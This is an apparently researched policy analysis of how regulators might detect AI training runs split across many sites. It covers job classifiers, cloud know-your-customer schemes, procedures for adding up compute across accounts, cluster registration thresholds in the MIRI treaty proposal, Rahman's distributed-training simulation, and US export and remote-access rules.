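Three in four alarms would be false. For nine in ten to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.11%. *Governing Through the Cloud* warned in 2024 that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

These rates come from 30-second samples of an experimental mix of jobs. A real job may run for days, so a provider could average thousands of samples and remove most random errors. Averaging would not correct errors on a job that always resembles training, and the experiments left out some common types of job, such as inference for many users at once. The provider can also choose how confident the classifier must be before it flags a job. A regulator looking for hidden training would presumably accept more false alarms than a company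 that wants to keep its customers.

Filtering by size would help more than adjusting the classifier. If the provider checks only its 200 largest jobs and half of them are training, the same error rates give 99 true alarms and 3 false ones. Filtering by size works for conventional frontier training, because very few customers rent thousands of chips, but not for a run divided among many small sites, where each part is the size of an ordinary job.

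### One small part of a run spread over many sites

The chip-level methods would probably recognize a node in a low-communication run as training, because it trains in the ordinary way between exchanges. Rahman and Tajdari tested only single machines with up to eight chips, which limits what their results show about frontier clusters. Participants in the Covenant run needed at least eight B200s each, however, so the tests come close to that run's hardware. None of the four experiments included a run spread over several sites.

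Knowing that a job is training would not tell the provider much, because many customers legally train or fine-tune small models on eight chips, far below any threshold. The chips' power draw and utilization do not show whether the result stays with the customer or becomes part of a much larger model. To find out, someone would have to connect the job with others elsewhere and add up their compute.

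A meter on a whole facility is even less suited to finding a single node. In the main simulations, the training run took 90% of the facility's AI power, whereas eight chips in a large data center would take a tiny fraction. Gaming cards in people's homes have no cloud provider to monitor them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier works on such cards, but only the cards' owners can read the counters.

A node in a decentralized training run differs from an ordinary small job because it regularly exchanges data with other sites. Conventional training sends almost nothing over the internet, so Seferis and Fist argue that a cloud provider should be suspicious of a job that looks like training and also exchanges data externally. They expect this traffic to be noticeable at frontier scale even if new methods reduce it a thousandfold. They concede that their approach would fail if the parts of a model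 could be trained with almost no communication.

An internet provider is in a weaker position, because it does not know which connections lead to AI chips. Most traffic is encrypted, so the provider can analyze only its volume and destination. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated training with nodes of up to 16 H100-equivalents and found that together they could exceed 10²⁵ FLOP while each used less than 40 megabits a second. The average American home connection offers 310 megabits a second down and 57 up. The simulation extrapolates from much smaller experiments, but its traffic figure would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion.

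The comparison covers speed but not monthly volume. A connection carrying 40 megabits a second day and night would transfer about 13 terabytes a month, as much as eight high-definition films streaming continuously. That would be unusual for a home, but not for a business that hosts video or backs up its files. Rahman also argues that a determined operator could make the traffic hard to recognize without slowing the training.

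False alarms would be a bigger problem here than in the cloud. If an internet provider screened a million connections and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of them, it would have 1,000 false alarms, about three times the 330 nodes in Agora's entire network. Rahman rates the effectiveness of this kind of monitoring as "very low" against both governments and private groups, and recommends against it.

Companies that relay the updates may be better placed to recognize training than the participants' internet providers. Cloudflare, whose storage service carried Covenant's updates, could in principle have noticed a pattern that no participant's provider could see. A peer-to-peer network might have no such company.

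### What customers would give up

None of these methods requires access to a customer's code, data or model, but the measurements can still reveal sensitive information, and more detailed measurements reveal more. Kimpson and colleagues cite research that recovered the design of AI models from the magnetic signals of the chips running them, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite an attack that reconstructed users' text. An inspector's probe could therefore be used to steal trade secrets or read private conversations.

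Inspectors could reduce this risk by recording less. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but their detector worked almost as well when they cut the rate 256-fold. Rahman and Tajdari needed only one reading a second from each counter. Seferis and Fist suggest replacing customers' names with identifiers in reports that leave the company.

False alarms also intrude on customers' privacy. In the example of 10,000 jobs, the provider would have to question the customers behind 303 innocent ones, and some might be able to clear themselves only by showing the code that the monitoring was meant to keep private. If the provider looks only at very large jobs, false alarms affect a handful of companies, most of which already deal with regulators. Extending the search to eight-chip jobs would also affect universities, hospitals and small firms. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*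 (2024) listed reliable classification that preserves customers' privacy as an unsolved problem. The 2026 classifiers need less private information than a code review would, but their error rates are still too high for a search among small jobs.

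## Adding up reports across sites, cloud providers and customers

When a training run is split across cloud companies, each company can see only the part on its own machines, even if it recognizes that part as a training job. Proposals for adding up the parts start from *know-your-customer* (KYC) rules, which require sellers of computing power to identify their customers.

### Where a threshold for each facility fails

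Checking every customer of every data center would be a huge burden, so KYC proposals usually cover only customers who use a great deal of compute. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, objected that people can learn from such a threshold how to avoid the check. If the threshold applies to each facility separately, a developer can stay below it by dividing a run among enough facilities. Ball was writing in 2024, soon after the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, which had a KYC clause for any customer using enough compute to train a model the bill covered.

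The objection is strongest against rules that treat each building separately. A cloud company that bills one customer for chips in five of its data centers can easily add them up. This is harder when a training run is split between companies, or between accounts that a company doesn't know belong together. Ball was unsure whether anyone could train a model across data centers with different owners. Macrocosmos has since done so with Orion-100B, though with only 48 chips. Ball had less visible developers in mind, and was not very worried that OpenAI or another leading company would hide its training this way.

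### From identity checks to a running total

Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, recommended a KYC scheme to the US Commerce Department, drawing on a longer paper they had published that year. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which they wrote with six others, argued that American rules should cover domestic customers as well as foreign ones. Seferis and Fist then worked out how to combine separate jobs. Together, these proposals amount to the following scheme:

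1. The provider checks the identity of each large customer, including its key staff and its *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own the company. This should expose shell companies.
2. The provider logs the customer's chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour). It receives warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cuts off any customer who reaches the threshold without having passed the identity check.
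3. The provider reports large training jobs to a central body, using an identifier instead of the customer's name.
4. The central body looks for jobs that belong together.
5. It adds up their compute and orders an inspection if the total is too high.

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s working at 40% of their peak speed:

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 7 × 10⁷

The two warnings would therefore come at about 35 million and 56 million chip-hours. The whole run would cost about $350 million at $5 a chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan assumed in 2023.

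The identifiers in the third step work only if every provider uses the same one for the same customer. If Amazon calls a customer 4417 and Google calls it 9032, the central body would count it as two customers. The identifier would have to come from something both companies check, such as a company registration number, and somebody would need to keep a record of which customer each identifier refers to, so that inspectors know whom to visit.

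Providers could also compare customer lists with each other. Heim and Egan suggest *private set intersection*, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. A provider would learn only that a customer close to the threshold also uses a lot of compute elsewhere. For smaller customers, they want a report every six months on how much compute providers sell to each region. This would show an unusual rise in small jobs from one country even if no single customer was near the threshold.

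### The Seferis-Fist procedure

Seferis and Fist give a detailed procedure for linking jobs and adding them up. It takes one customer's jobs, keeps those that their three-threshold rule labels as possible training, and makes three checks for every period in which the customer was active:

- **Sequential jobs:** add up the compute of jobs that ran one after another.
- **Parallel jobs:** add up the compute of jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, D.
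- **Both together:** add up combinations of sequential and parallel jobs that exchanged more than D.

The customer is referred for inspection if any of these totals reaches C, or if a total divided by the time taken reaches the speed threshold R. C is the legal threshold, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, not the lower figure of 10²⁴ FLOP used to classify a single job.

Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer divides the work equally between two cloud accounts, so each uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 60% of a threshold of 10²⁶. If the second account continues where the first stopped, the sequential check adds the two together and flags the developer. If the accounts run side by side, the parallel check does the same, provided the accounts exchange more than D.

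The sequential check requires no evidence that the jobs are related. A company that trains five separate models in a row, each with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would reach a total of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and face an inspection, even though none of its models is near the threshold.

### Setting the speed and data thresholds

Forcing a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP to take at least three years puts R at the 10¹⁸ operations a second given earlier, or roughly 1,070 H100s. Seferis and Fist assume developers want to finish within 18 months, half that time, and frontier training typically lasts only about 100 days.

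In the example, each account would average about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second over 100 days, more than six times R. The procedure would therefore flag both accounts even if nobody knew they were connected. An inspector who checked only one would find 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the threshold, and would still have to discover the other account.

The speed threshold doesn't help with small nodes, since eight H100s at peak speed reach less than 1% of R. Lowering the threshold would bring in many more customers. For the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same three years give an R of about 107 H100s. According to Ball, universities have up to a few hundred AI chips each, so some could exceed that R.

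D is harder to set. Seferis and Fist would multiply the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then reduce the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe. In the example, each update is 2 terabytes, at two bytes per parameter. If the run needs 200,000 updates, conventional training would send 400,000 terabytes between the two accounts. Setting D at a thousandth of that gives 400 terabytes.

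DiLoCo, with one exchange every 500 steps, would send 800 terabytes, so the parallel check would still link the accounts. But the Covenant run exchanged updates 30 times less often than conventional training and compressed its messages by a factor of 146, which together reduced traffic by a factor of about 4,400. The same reduction here would leave about 90 terabytes, well below D. To link the accounts, a regulator would need to set D at around 40 terabytes, one ten-thousandth of conventional traffic. Over 100 days, that is an average of 37 megabits a second. Two unrelated customers could easily exchange that much for ordinary business reasons, so a lower D would also produce more false links.

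### Who counts as one customer

The procedure starts from a single customer's identity. If the two accounts in the example belong to companies with different names, it runs separately for each company and finds 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP each time. Each company would still be flagged for speed, but nobody would add their compute together. This is why Heim and Egan want providers to record who ultimately owns their customers.

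Ownership records can link subsidiaries and shell companies, but not the participants in an open network like Covenant's, who may be strangers renting chips for themselves. Only the data they exchange connects them, so a search would have to start by looking for customers who send data to the same place. Kryś and colleagues think monitoring data volumes and internet addresses might reveal a divided training run, but exchanges can be infrequent. INTELLECT-1's nodes synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

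Some methods involve no regular exchange. In the earlier example of three merged branches, there is no traffic between the branches for a provider to notice. Seferis and Fist concede this weakness, but they argue that nobody has shown that training the parts independently works at the frontier, and that each part of a frontier run would itself be large. The second argument is now weaker. The experiments they cite used four servers, and Agora has since trained a model on 330 nodes, although that model is much smaller than those at the frontier.

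### Which providers would have to take part

Seferis and Fist assume that there are fewer than ten capable cloud companies. That is plausible when a run needs tens of thousands of chips in one cluster, but low-communication training can also use smaller facilities. Heim and Egan cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, although only a minority of them had AI chips in 2023. A scheme limited to the best-known cloud companies would miss smaller ones such as Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed is suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips.

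The providers must also be willing to share what they know. Seferis and Fist say this is only partly in place. They see the main obstacle as political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to agree on a central body and a common procedure. They suggest that providers could begin exchanging information voluntarily.

None of this covers a developer that trains on its own chips, as several of the largest AI developers do, because there is no provider to identify the customer or report the job. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that a company shouldn't escape the rules by classifying its training as internal use. Google's cloud business, for example, would have to report Google's own training. That would close the legal gap, but the regulator would no longer have an independent source for the report. The rule also wouldn't cover a developer that owns chips but rents none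 to others, because it isn't a cloud provider.

### What American rules require

The United States came closest to a general KYC scheme in January 2024, when the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, proposed *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), the companies would also have had to make sure that foreign resellers identified their own customers, and to report transactions involving large AI models that someone could use in cyberattacks. Ball asked how a cloud company was supposed to know what a model could do before it was trained.

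Ball expected the Commerce Department to finalize the rule, but AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders the rule was based on. A separate Commerce proposal from September 2024, under which developers would have reported their own large training runs and clusters, also depended on the revoked order.

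American policy on cloud computing has since concentrated on China. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that advisory opinions from 2009 and 2014 did not treat renting out computing power over the internet as an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. In January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for licenses to export certain chips to China, including that the recipient use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

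Two bills would go further:

- **The Remote Access Security Act** would require foreign entities to obtain a license before using controlled technology through the cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, the last step listed on PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* page.
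- **The Cloud Security Act**, which two members of the House introduced in June, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

The Commerce Department acted before the Senate did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim rule in force since 19 November. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate direct and indirect ownership. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops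 and social networks.

The rule's threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes, added up across chips. An H100 has about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, somewhat below the 1,070 in the Seferis-Fist calculation. At peak speed, 760 H100s would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations.

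This threshold applies to the total across "linked data centers" as well as to each facility. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. One company's connected sites could well fit that description, but the data centers of two unrelated cloud companies that each rent 500 H100s to the same Chinese firm probably would not, even if the firm trained a single model on all 1,000. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how it adds up sites before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

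The rule is no substitute for the scheme that Heim, Egan and others proposed, because it does not distinguish training from most other uses of chips and does not apply to American or European customers. A regulator enforcing California's or the EU's threshold would learn little from it.

### Cost, confidentiality and competition

Supporters of KYC for cloud companies often point to banking, where similar checks are routine but expensive. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States and Canada spent $56.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. They expect a compute scheme to cost far less, because banks must handle every customer and every transaction over $10,000, while only a few developers would come near 10²⁶ FLOP, and those developers can afford the paperwork. Cloud companies also have more time to act than banks, because a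 training run lasts for weeks and the provider can cut off access at any point.

A high threshold would also avoid much of the noise that bank reporting produces. Banks must report large cash transactions whether or not they look suspicious, so many reports concern people who have done nothing wrong. A compute scheme would have the same problem if regulators lowered the threshold to find small nodes. At Cruz's price of $50 an hour, a Covenant node costs $8,400 a week, which is close to the banks' $10,000 reporting threshold. If a scheme reported every customer who spent that much, most of the reports would be about ordinary businesses and researchers.

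Cloud companies would like to limit how much they have to investigate. The i2Coalition, a trade group, asked in its *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) on the Commerce Department's proposal that providers be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. This would be cheap and would keep providers out of customers' code. But a false certification is hard to disprove, and the scheme is meant to check what developers say. Providers could compare certifications with their billing records, which would expose a customer who claimed to be training a small model but used 50 million chip-hours, though not a customer with only a small share of a divided run.

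Confidentiality is a selling point for cloud companies, and some offer services designed so that they cannot see what a customer is doing. Heim and Egan expect a strong backlash against any rule that weakens this protection, so they recommend using information that providers already collect, such as chip-hours. Even a developer's total compute use can be sensitive, because some cloud companies develop AI themselves or partner closely with developers, and could learn a competitor's plans from it. Sharing such reports could also break antitrust law. To reduce both risks, Heim and Egan suggest that companies send the information only to the government or use private set intersection.

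*Governing Through the Cloud* predicts little effect on competition between cloud companies, because the rules would apply only to providers that can support very large jobs. Competition between countries is a more serious concern. If the United States acted alone, customers could move to providers in countries with fewer rules, and American companies could transfer their overseas data centers to foreign owners. Heim and Egan think data-protection laws and the advantages of a nearby data center would slow this movement at first, but that in the long run the scheme would need other countries to adopt similar rules.

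## Registering clusters by computing power, memory and connection

A register of computing clusters would require owners to report where each cluster is and how much computing power it has, before any training begins. The regulator would then know where large training runs could take place. The register would also cover developers that train on their own chips, whom reports from cloud companies miss. But regulators would have to define a cluster by deciding how much computing power is enough to matter and which chips count as part of the same cluster.

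### Three definitions

| Instrument | Computing power | Which chips count together |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁰ operations a second | Machines in a single data center with network links above 100 Gbit/s |
| Commerce Department proposal (2024) | More than 10²⁰ operations a second | Machines with network links above 300 Gbit/s, at any number of sites |
| MIRI's proposed treaty (2025) | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second | Chips that are in the same place, have links between servers above 25 Gbit/s in total, or are networked to work together |

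None of these is in force, since the Commerce proposal depended on the revoked executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a newer order, 14409, that expands voluntary oversight of advanced models but does not require licensing.

The two American definitions were meant for very large clusters. A cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach 10²⁰ operations a second with 16-bit numbers, or half as many if the regulator counts the faster 8-bit operations. Such a cluster, running at 40% of its peak speed, would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the order's threshold for reporting a model. The Commerce Department estimated in its proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

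Those companies would have told the department every quarter about any such cluster they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months, and answered its questions within 30 days. The department estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected that the department had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. Annual reports would save some paperwork, but a frontier training run lasts only about 100 days and could begin and end between two of them.

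MIRI's proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets a threshold about 6,300 times lower. Each country would have 120 days to list its clusters, including the type, number and location of the chips and the connections between them. Every cluster above the threshold would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors, and countries would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A small owner might have to move its chips into a larger data center and use them remotely.

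Scher and colleagues set the registration threshold at 16 H100s to fit the treaty's limits on training. The treaty would require approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. Using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach the first limit and two years to reach the second. An owner of unregistered chips could therefore train a small model, but training a banned one would be impractically slow. The threshold would affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

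Enforcement also limits how low the threshold can go. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their own threshold is well below 100 chips.

### What the connection clause was for

A rule needs a test of which chips count as one cluster. Otherwise, a hospital chain with a few chips at each site would own a reportable cluster once the total reached the threshold, even if the chips never exchanged data.

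Connection speed was a sensible test when the definitions were new, because conventional training exchanges data at every step. If two sites train a model with 72 billion parameters, the size of Covenant's, and each step takes one second, each site has to send 144 gigabytes a second at two bytes per parameter. That is about 1,150 Gbit/s, well above all three limits in the table. MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center.

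Low-communication training lets sites train a model together without a fast connection. With Covenant's 4,400-fold reduction in traffic, the same two sites would need an average of about 0.26 Gbit/s, around a hundredth of MIRI's limit. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that goes further, sending the model in parts while the chips continue training, so they don't have to wait for a slow connection.

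The single-site condition made the executive order the weakest of the three. A company with 40,000 H100s in each of three data centers would have had no cluster to report, even if it trained one model on all of them. It would still have had to report the model if the run exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. But the order also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report certain foreign customers, and the provisional test for those reports required both 10²⁶ FLOP and a cluster at a single site, so a foreign customer's distributed run would not have met that test at any size.

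In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis for the law firm Fenwick, Harned warned that distributed methods might allow frontier training without triggering the cluster rules. Harned also noted that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, used the order's figures but dropped the single-site condition. The Commerce Department's proposal dropped it too, and would have counted machines as one cluster even if they were connected only through other machines, so a chain of linked data centers could have qualified. However, its text still referred to "data center networking", and a company could have argued that this did not include a long-distance line between two cities.

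One clause of MIRI's definition treats chips "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster however slowly they communicate, so a low-communication run above 16 H100-equivalents is already covered on paper. MIRI's speed threshold might also cover some of these runs, because it applies to the total bandwidth between separate machines. Read literally, 625 nodes with 40 Mbit/s each would reach 25 Gbit/s, but a regulator would have to know which nodes to add up.

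### Rahman's simulation

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator to find out what a well-funded developer could train on nodes that each stay within 16 H100-equivalents. It assumes ordinary internet connections of 100 Mbit/s and a regulator who is actively looking for hidden training. The simulator counts all the operations the nodes perform and multiplies them by an efficiency factor, η, to estimate how much computing a single cluster would need for the same progress:

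effective compute = total operations × η

The factor η is itself a product of several penalties. One is for exchanging updates rarely. For a model with 250 billion parameters that exchanges them every 50 steps, the simulator keeps

1 − 0.05 × log₁₀(50) ≈ 0.915

of the compute. Compressing the updates costs only another 1%, based on Covenant's results. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies of the model that have learned from different data, which leaves between 15% and 90% of the compute. If it leaves half, η is 0.915 × 0.99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.45. A further penalty applies when a model is too large for one node and several nodes have to share each copy.

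The simulator also limits how long a run can last. A very long run makes little sense if a competitor can start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still finish first. Rahman uses a formula from Epoch AI for the longest worthwhile run:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of hardware performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that MIRI's treaty would slow these rates to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, which gives

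T = 1 / (0.058 + 0.405 + 0.030) ≈ 2.03 years

or about 740 days.

Rahman finds that developers could exceed legal thresholds using unregistered hardware that costs about $1.6 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶.

These prices depend heavily on the two-year limit. Rahman argues that the conclusion would hold for runs of six months. But a developer with a quarter of the time needs about four times as much hardware, and probably more, because efficiency falls as nodes are added. Rahman also assumes, in the developer's favor, that the developer has enough text to train at 10²⁶ FLOP without repeating any and that no node finishes late.

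The evidence is much better for the lowest figure than for the highest. Rahman fitted the main penalties to experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B, a later check on the simulator, did better than some of the original assumptions, but its total compute is still below the lowest threshold. More cautious assumptions about sharing a model between nodes reduce the estimate of useful compute at 2,000 nodes by 49%. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact values very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

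Developers can also exceed a computing threshold more easily than they can train a model as good as that much computing would normally produce. Small nodes have little memory, which pushes developers toward models that are too small for the amount of computing used. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model no better than a suitably sized one trained in a single cluster with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifth of the computing used in the run. At 10²⁴ FLOP, this loss almost disappears.

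A developer seems to have little reason to spend billions of dollars to escape California's law, since Rahman gives its maximum penalty as $1 million. Hiding hardware makes more sense under a ban like MIRI's, where the developer cannot legally train the model at all. In the simulation, violations also cost the least under such a ban.

### Adding a limit on memory

The simulation showed a weakness in measuring clusters by computing power alone. Each node normally holds a complete copy of the model, so the node's memory limits the model's size. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a group of them can stay below 16 H100-equivalents while holding a much larger model than 16 H100s could.

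Rahman therefore proposed a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with data-center AI chips. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each have that much. An owner would have to register a cluster that exceeded either limit. MIRI announced the change in April in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) and has added it to the treaty.

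According to Rahman, the memory limit would cut the largest model that fits on one unregistered node from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. This implies about 14 bytes per parameter during training, two for the parameter itself and the rest for gradients and other running values. The developer could accept a smaller model and train it for too long, or split each copy across several nodes and lose efficiency to the traffic between them.

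Rahman estimates that matching the original quality would take about five times as many nodes, and that a 10²⁵ FLOP model would cost about 50% more. The April post also estimates five times as many nodes but says the cost "nearly doubles". It refers to frontier-scale models without giving a compute figure, so the two cost estimates may be for runs of different sizes. On either estimate, a developer who could afford the original run could probably afford the new one. MIRI is more concerned with the number of nodes, because each one requires purchases, premises and technicians that could reveal the operation.

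### One new server is enough

Rahman rates the burden of the memory limit as low. Workstations with four to eight chips would stay below it, as would standard eight-chip servers, which Rahman lists at 640 gigabytes. That figure is correct for H100s, but Nvidia's newer B200 has 192 gigabytes:

8 × 192 = 1,536 gigabytes

A single B200 server is therefore 20% over the memory limit. It would need registering even without the memory rule, because its eight chips equal about 18 H100s in computing power, which is above the treaty's original limit of 16. This estimate is based on Rahman's figures for this generation of chips, which imply about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip.

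This changes who bears the burden. Covenant asked each participant for at least eight B200s, so all of them would have had to register before joining any training run. A university department or hospital that bought one current server for its own research would also have to register. Under a rule like the Commerce Department's, which only requires information, registering might take a few hours of paperwork. Under MIRI's treaty, it could mean inspections and moving the server to another building.

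The memory limit could also cover more hardware than Rahman intends. Rahman counts only HBM, which gaming cards do not have, but the treaty refers to "accelerator memory", which a regulator could apply to a room full of gaming cards.

### How fixed thresholds age

As chips improve, a limit set in H100s covers smaller and cheaper clusters every year. Sixteen H100s fill two servers, but seven B200s have about the same computing power and fit in one. Rahman cites a 1.37-fold yearly improvement in computing speed per dollar. If that continues, the $500,000 of hardware in MIRI's threshold will cost about $100,000 by 2030. The memory limit is becoming outdated at about the same rate, since a B200 has 2.4 times the memory of an H100 and about 2.3 times the speed.

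Faster chips would also have reduced the number needed to reach the American threshold, but from a much higher starting point. About 44,000 chips of the B200's generation reach 10²⁰ operations a second, compared with 101,000 H100s. The Commerce Department expected more companies to cross the threshold over time and planned to update it.

Although faster hardware is a reason to raise a threshold, better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls by a factor of three each year. To keep covering models of the same ability, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three, when a single H100 would exceed it. Rahman assumes that training efficiency would improve more slowly under the treaty, by 50% a year, but the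 limit would still have to fall below five H100s after three years.

A regulator cannot follow both trends. Raising the limit spares universities and small companies but allows more capable models to be trained on unregistered hardware, while lowering it eventually brings in personal computers. Scher and colleagues say that the limit may have to drop to 8 H100-equivalents, but they do not want to monitor consumer machines and doubt that anyone could. They propose restricting research into better training methods so that the limit stays effective for longer. Such restrictions are far more intrusive than a register, and Scher and colleagues accept that they are normally a bad idea. Governments that only want reports from the largest developers would probably only need to raise the limit occasionally.

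Under the treaty, the head of its technical body could immediately change the size at which a cluster must be reported if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Raising the limit only releases some owners from their duties, but lowering it is harder because authorities then have to find machines that people bought legally when nobody had to report them.

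### Forbidding joint work and proving it

MIRI's treaty already forbids most of what the memory limit is meant to prevent. Owners may keep small groups of chips outside declared facilities, but they may not network them into a larger cluster, move them between sites to defeat monitoring, or split a cluster to escape registration. MIRI concedes in its April post that these rules are difficult to enforce. If inspectors found one small node, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

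The inspectors would then have to show that the node was connected to others, which power readings alone could not do. Software, stored files or payment records at the site could provide better evidence. Rahman expects that inspecting one node could sometimes expose a whole network, but is not certain a regulator could prove the connection.

Limits on computing power and memory avoid this problem, because an inspector only has to identify and count the chips. An owner with 20 unregistered H100s in one room has broken the rule whatever the chips were doing. A low limit therefore appeals to regulators, even though most of the owners it affects will never have trained anything with anyone else. Below the limit, the regulator still has to prove that nodes are working together, and a stricter limit means there are more of them and each is smaller. MIRI is counting on a larger network being easier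 to discover, even if each node reveals less about the rest.

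## Limits on interconnect and network bandwidth

A register of clusters uses connection speed only to decide which chips to count together. Governments can also limit the speed itself, by restricting exports of chips with fast links or by capping the internet connections between sites. The United States began restricting exports by link speed in 2022 and largely abandoned that approach a year later. Rahman advises against capping connections between sites.

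### Three kinds of link

Training uses links between chips in a server, between servers in a data center and between distant sites. Their speeds differ enormously.

| Link | Speed | Effect of low-communication training |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in one server | 4,800 Gbit/s, counting both directions (the 2022 export limit) | Still essential |
| Between servers in one data center | 400 Gbit/s or more | Less important if each server holds a full copy of the model |
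| Between sites, over the internet | 0.1 Gbit/s | Slow links become usable |

The lower two speeds are Rahman's figures for a modern data center and an ordinary internet connection.

DiLoCo and its successors reduce the traffic between complete copies of a model. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, processing a batch takes four seconds and exchanging updates over the internet takes 60. If the sites exchange updates after every batch, their chips compute for 4 seconds in every 64, or 6.25% of the time. With one exchange every 500 batches, they compute for 2,000 seconds in every 2,060, or 97%. Distance also matters much less, because sending such a large update takes far longer than the signal takes to travel between sites.

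These methods do not reduce the traffic inside a single copy of the model. Training a model with 72 billion parameters takes about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, at the roughly 14 bytes per parameter implied by Rahman's memory estimates. A B200 has 192 gigabytes, so at least six chips have to share each copy. They typically split each layer's calculation and exchange intermediate results, which requires very fast links. Kryś and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can cut this traffic as DiLoCo cut the traffic between copies. In Rahman's simulator, under cautious assumptions, splitting a copy into eight stages at different sites wastes 44% of the computing.

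Reinforcement learning, often the last stage of training, needs even less communication. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and the developer updates the parameters only after scoring those attempts. A machine that only generates attempts sends back text and scores instead of a correction for every parameter, so a limit on bandwidth would hardly slow it down.

### The American limit on chip-to-chip speed

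The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to export a chip to China if it met two conditions:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips, counting all its connections in both directions but not those to memory.
- Its speed was at least 4,800 on the scale later called total processing performance. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second reaches this figure exactly (300 × 16).

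The Bureau would normally refuse the license. But a chip needed a license only if it met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by slowing down the links while keeping the full processing speed. Nvidia designed its chips for China to stay below the link limit, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

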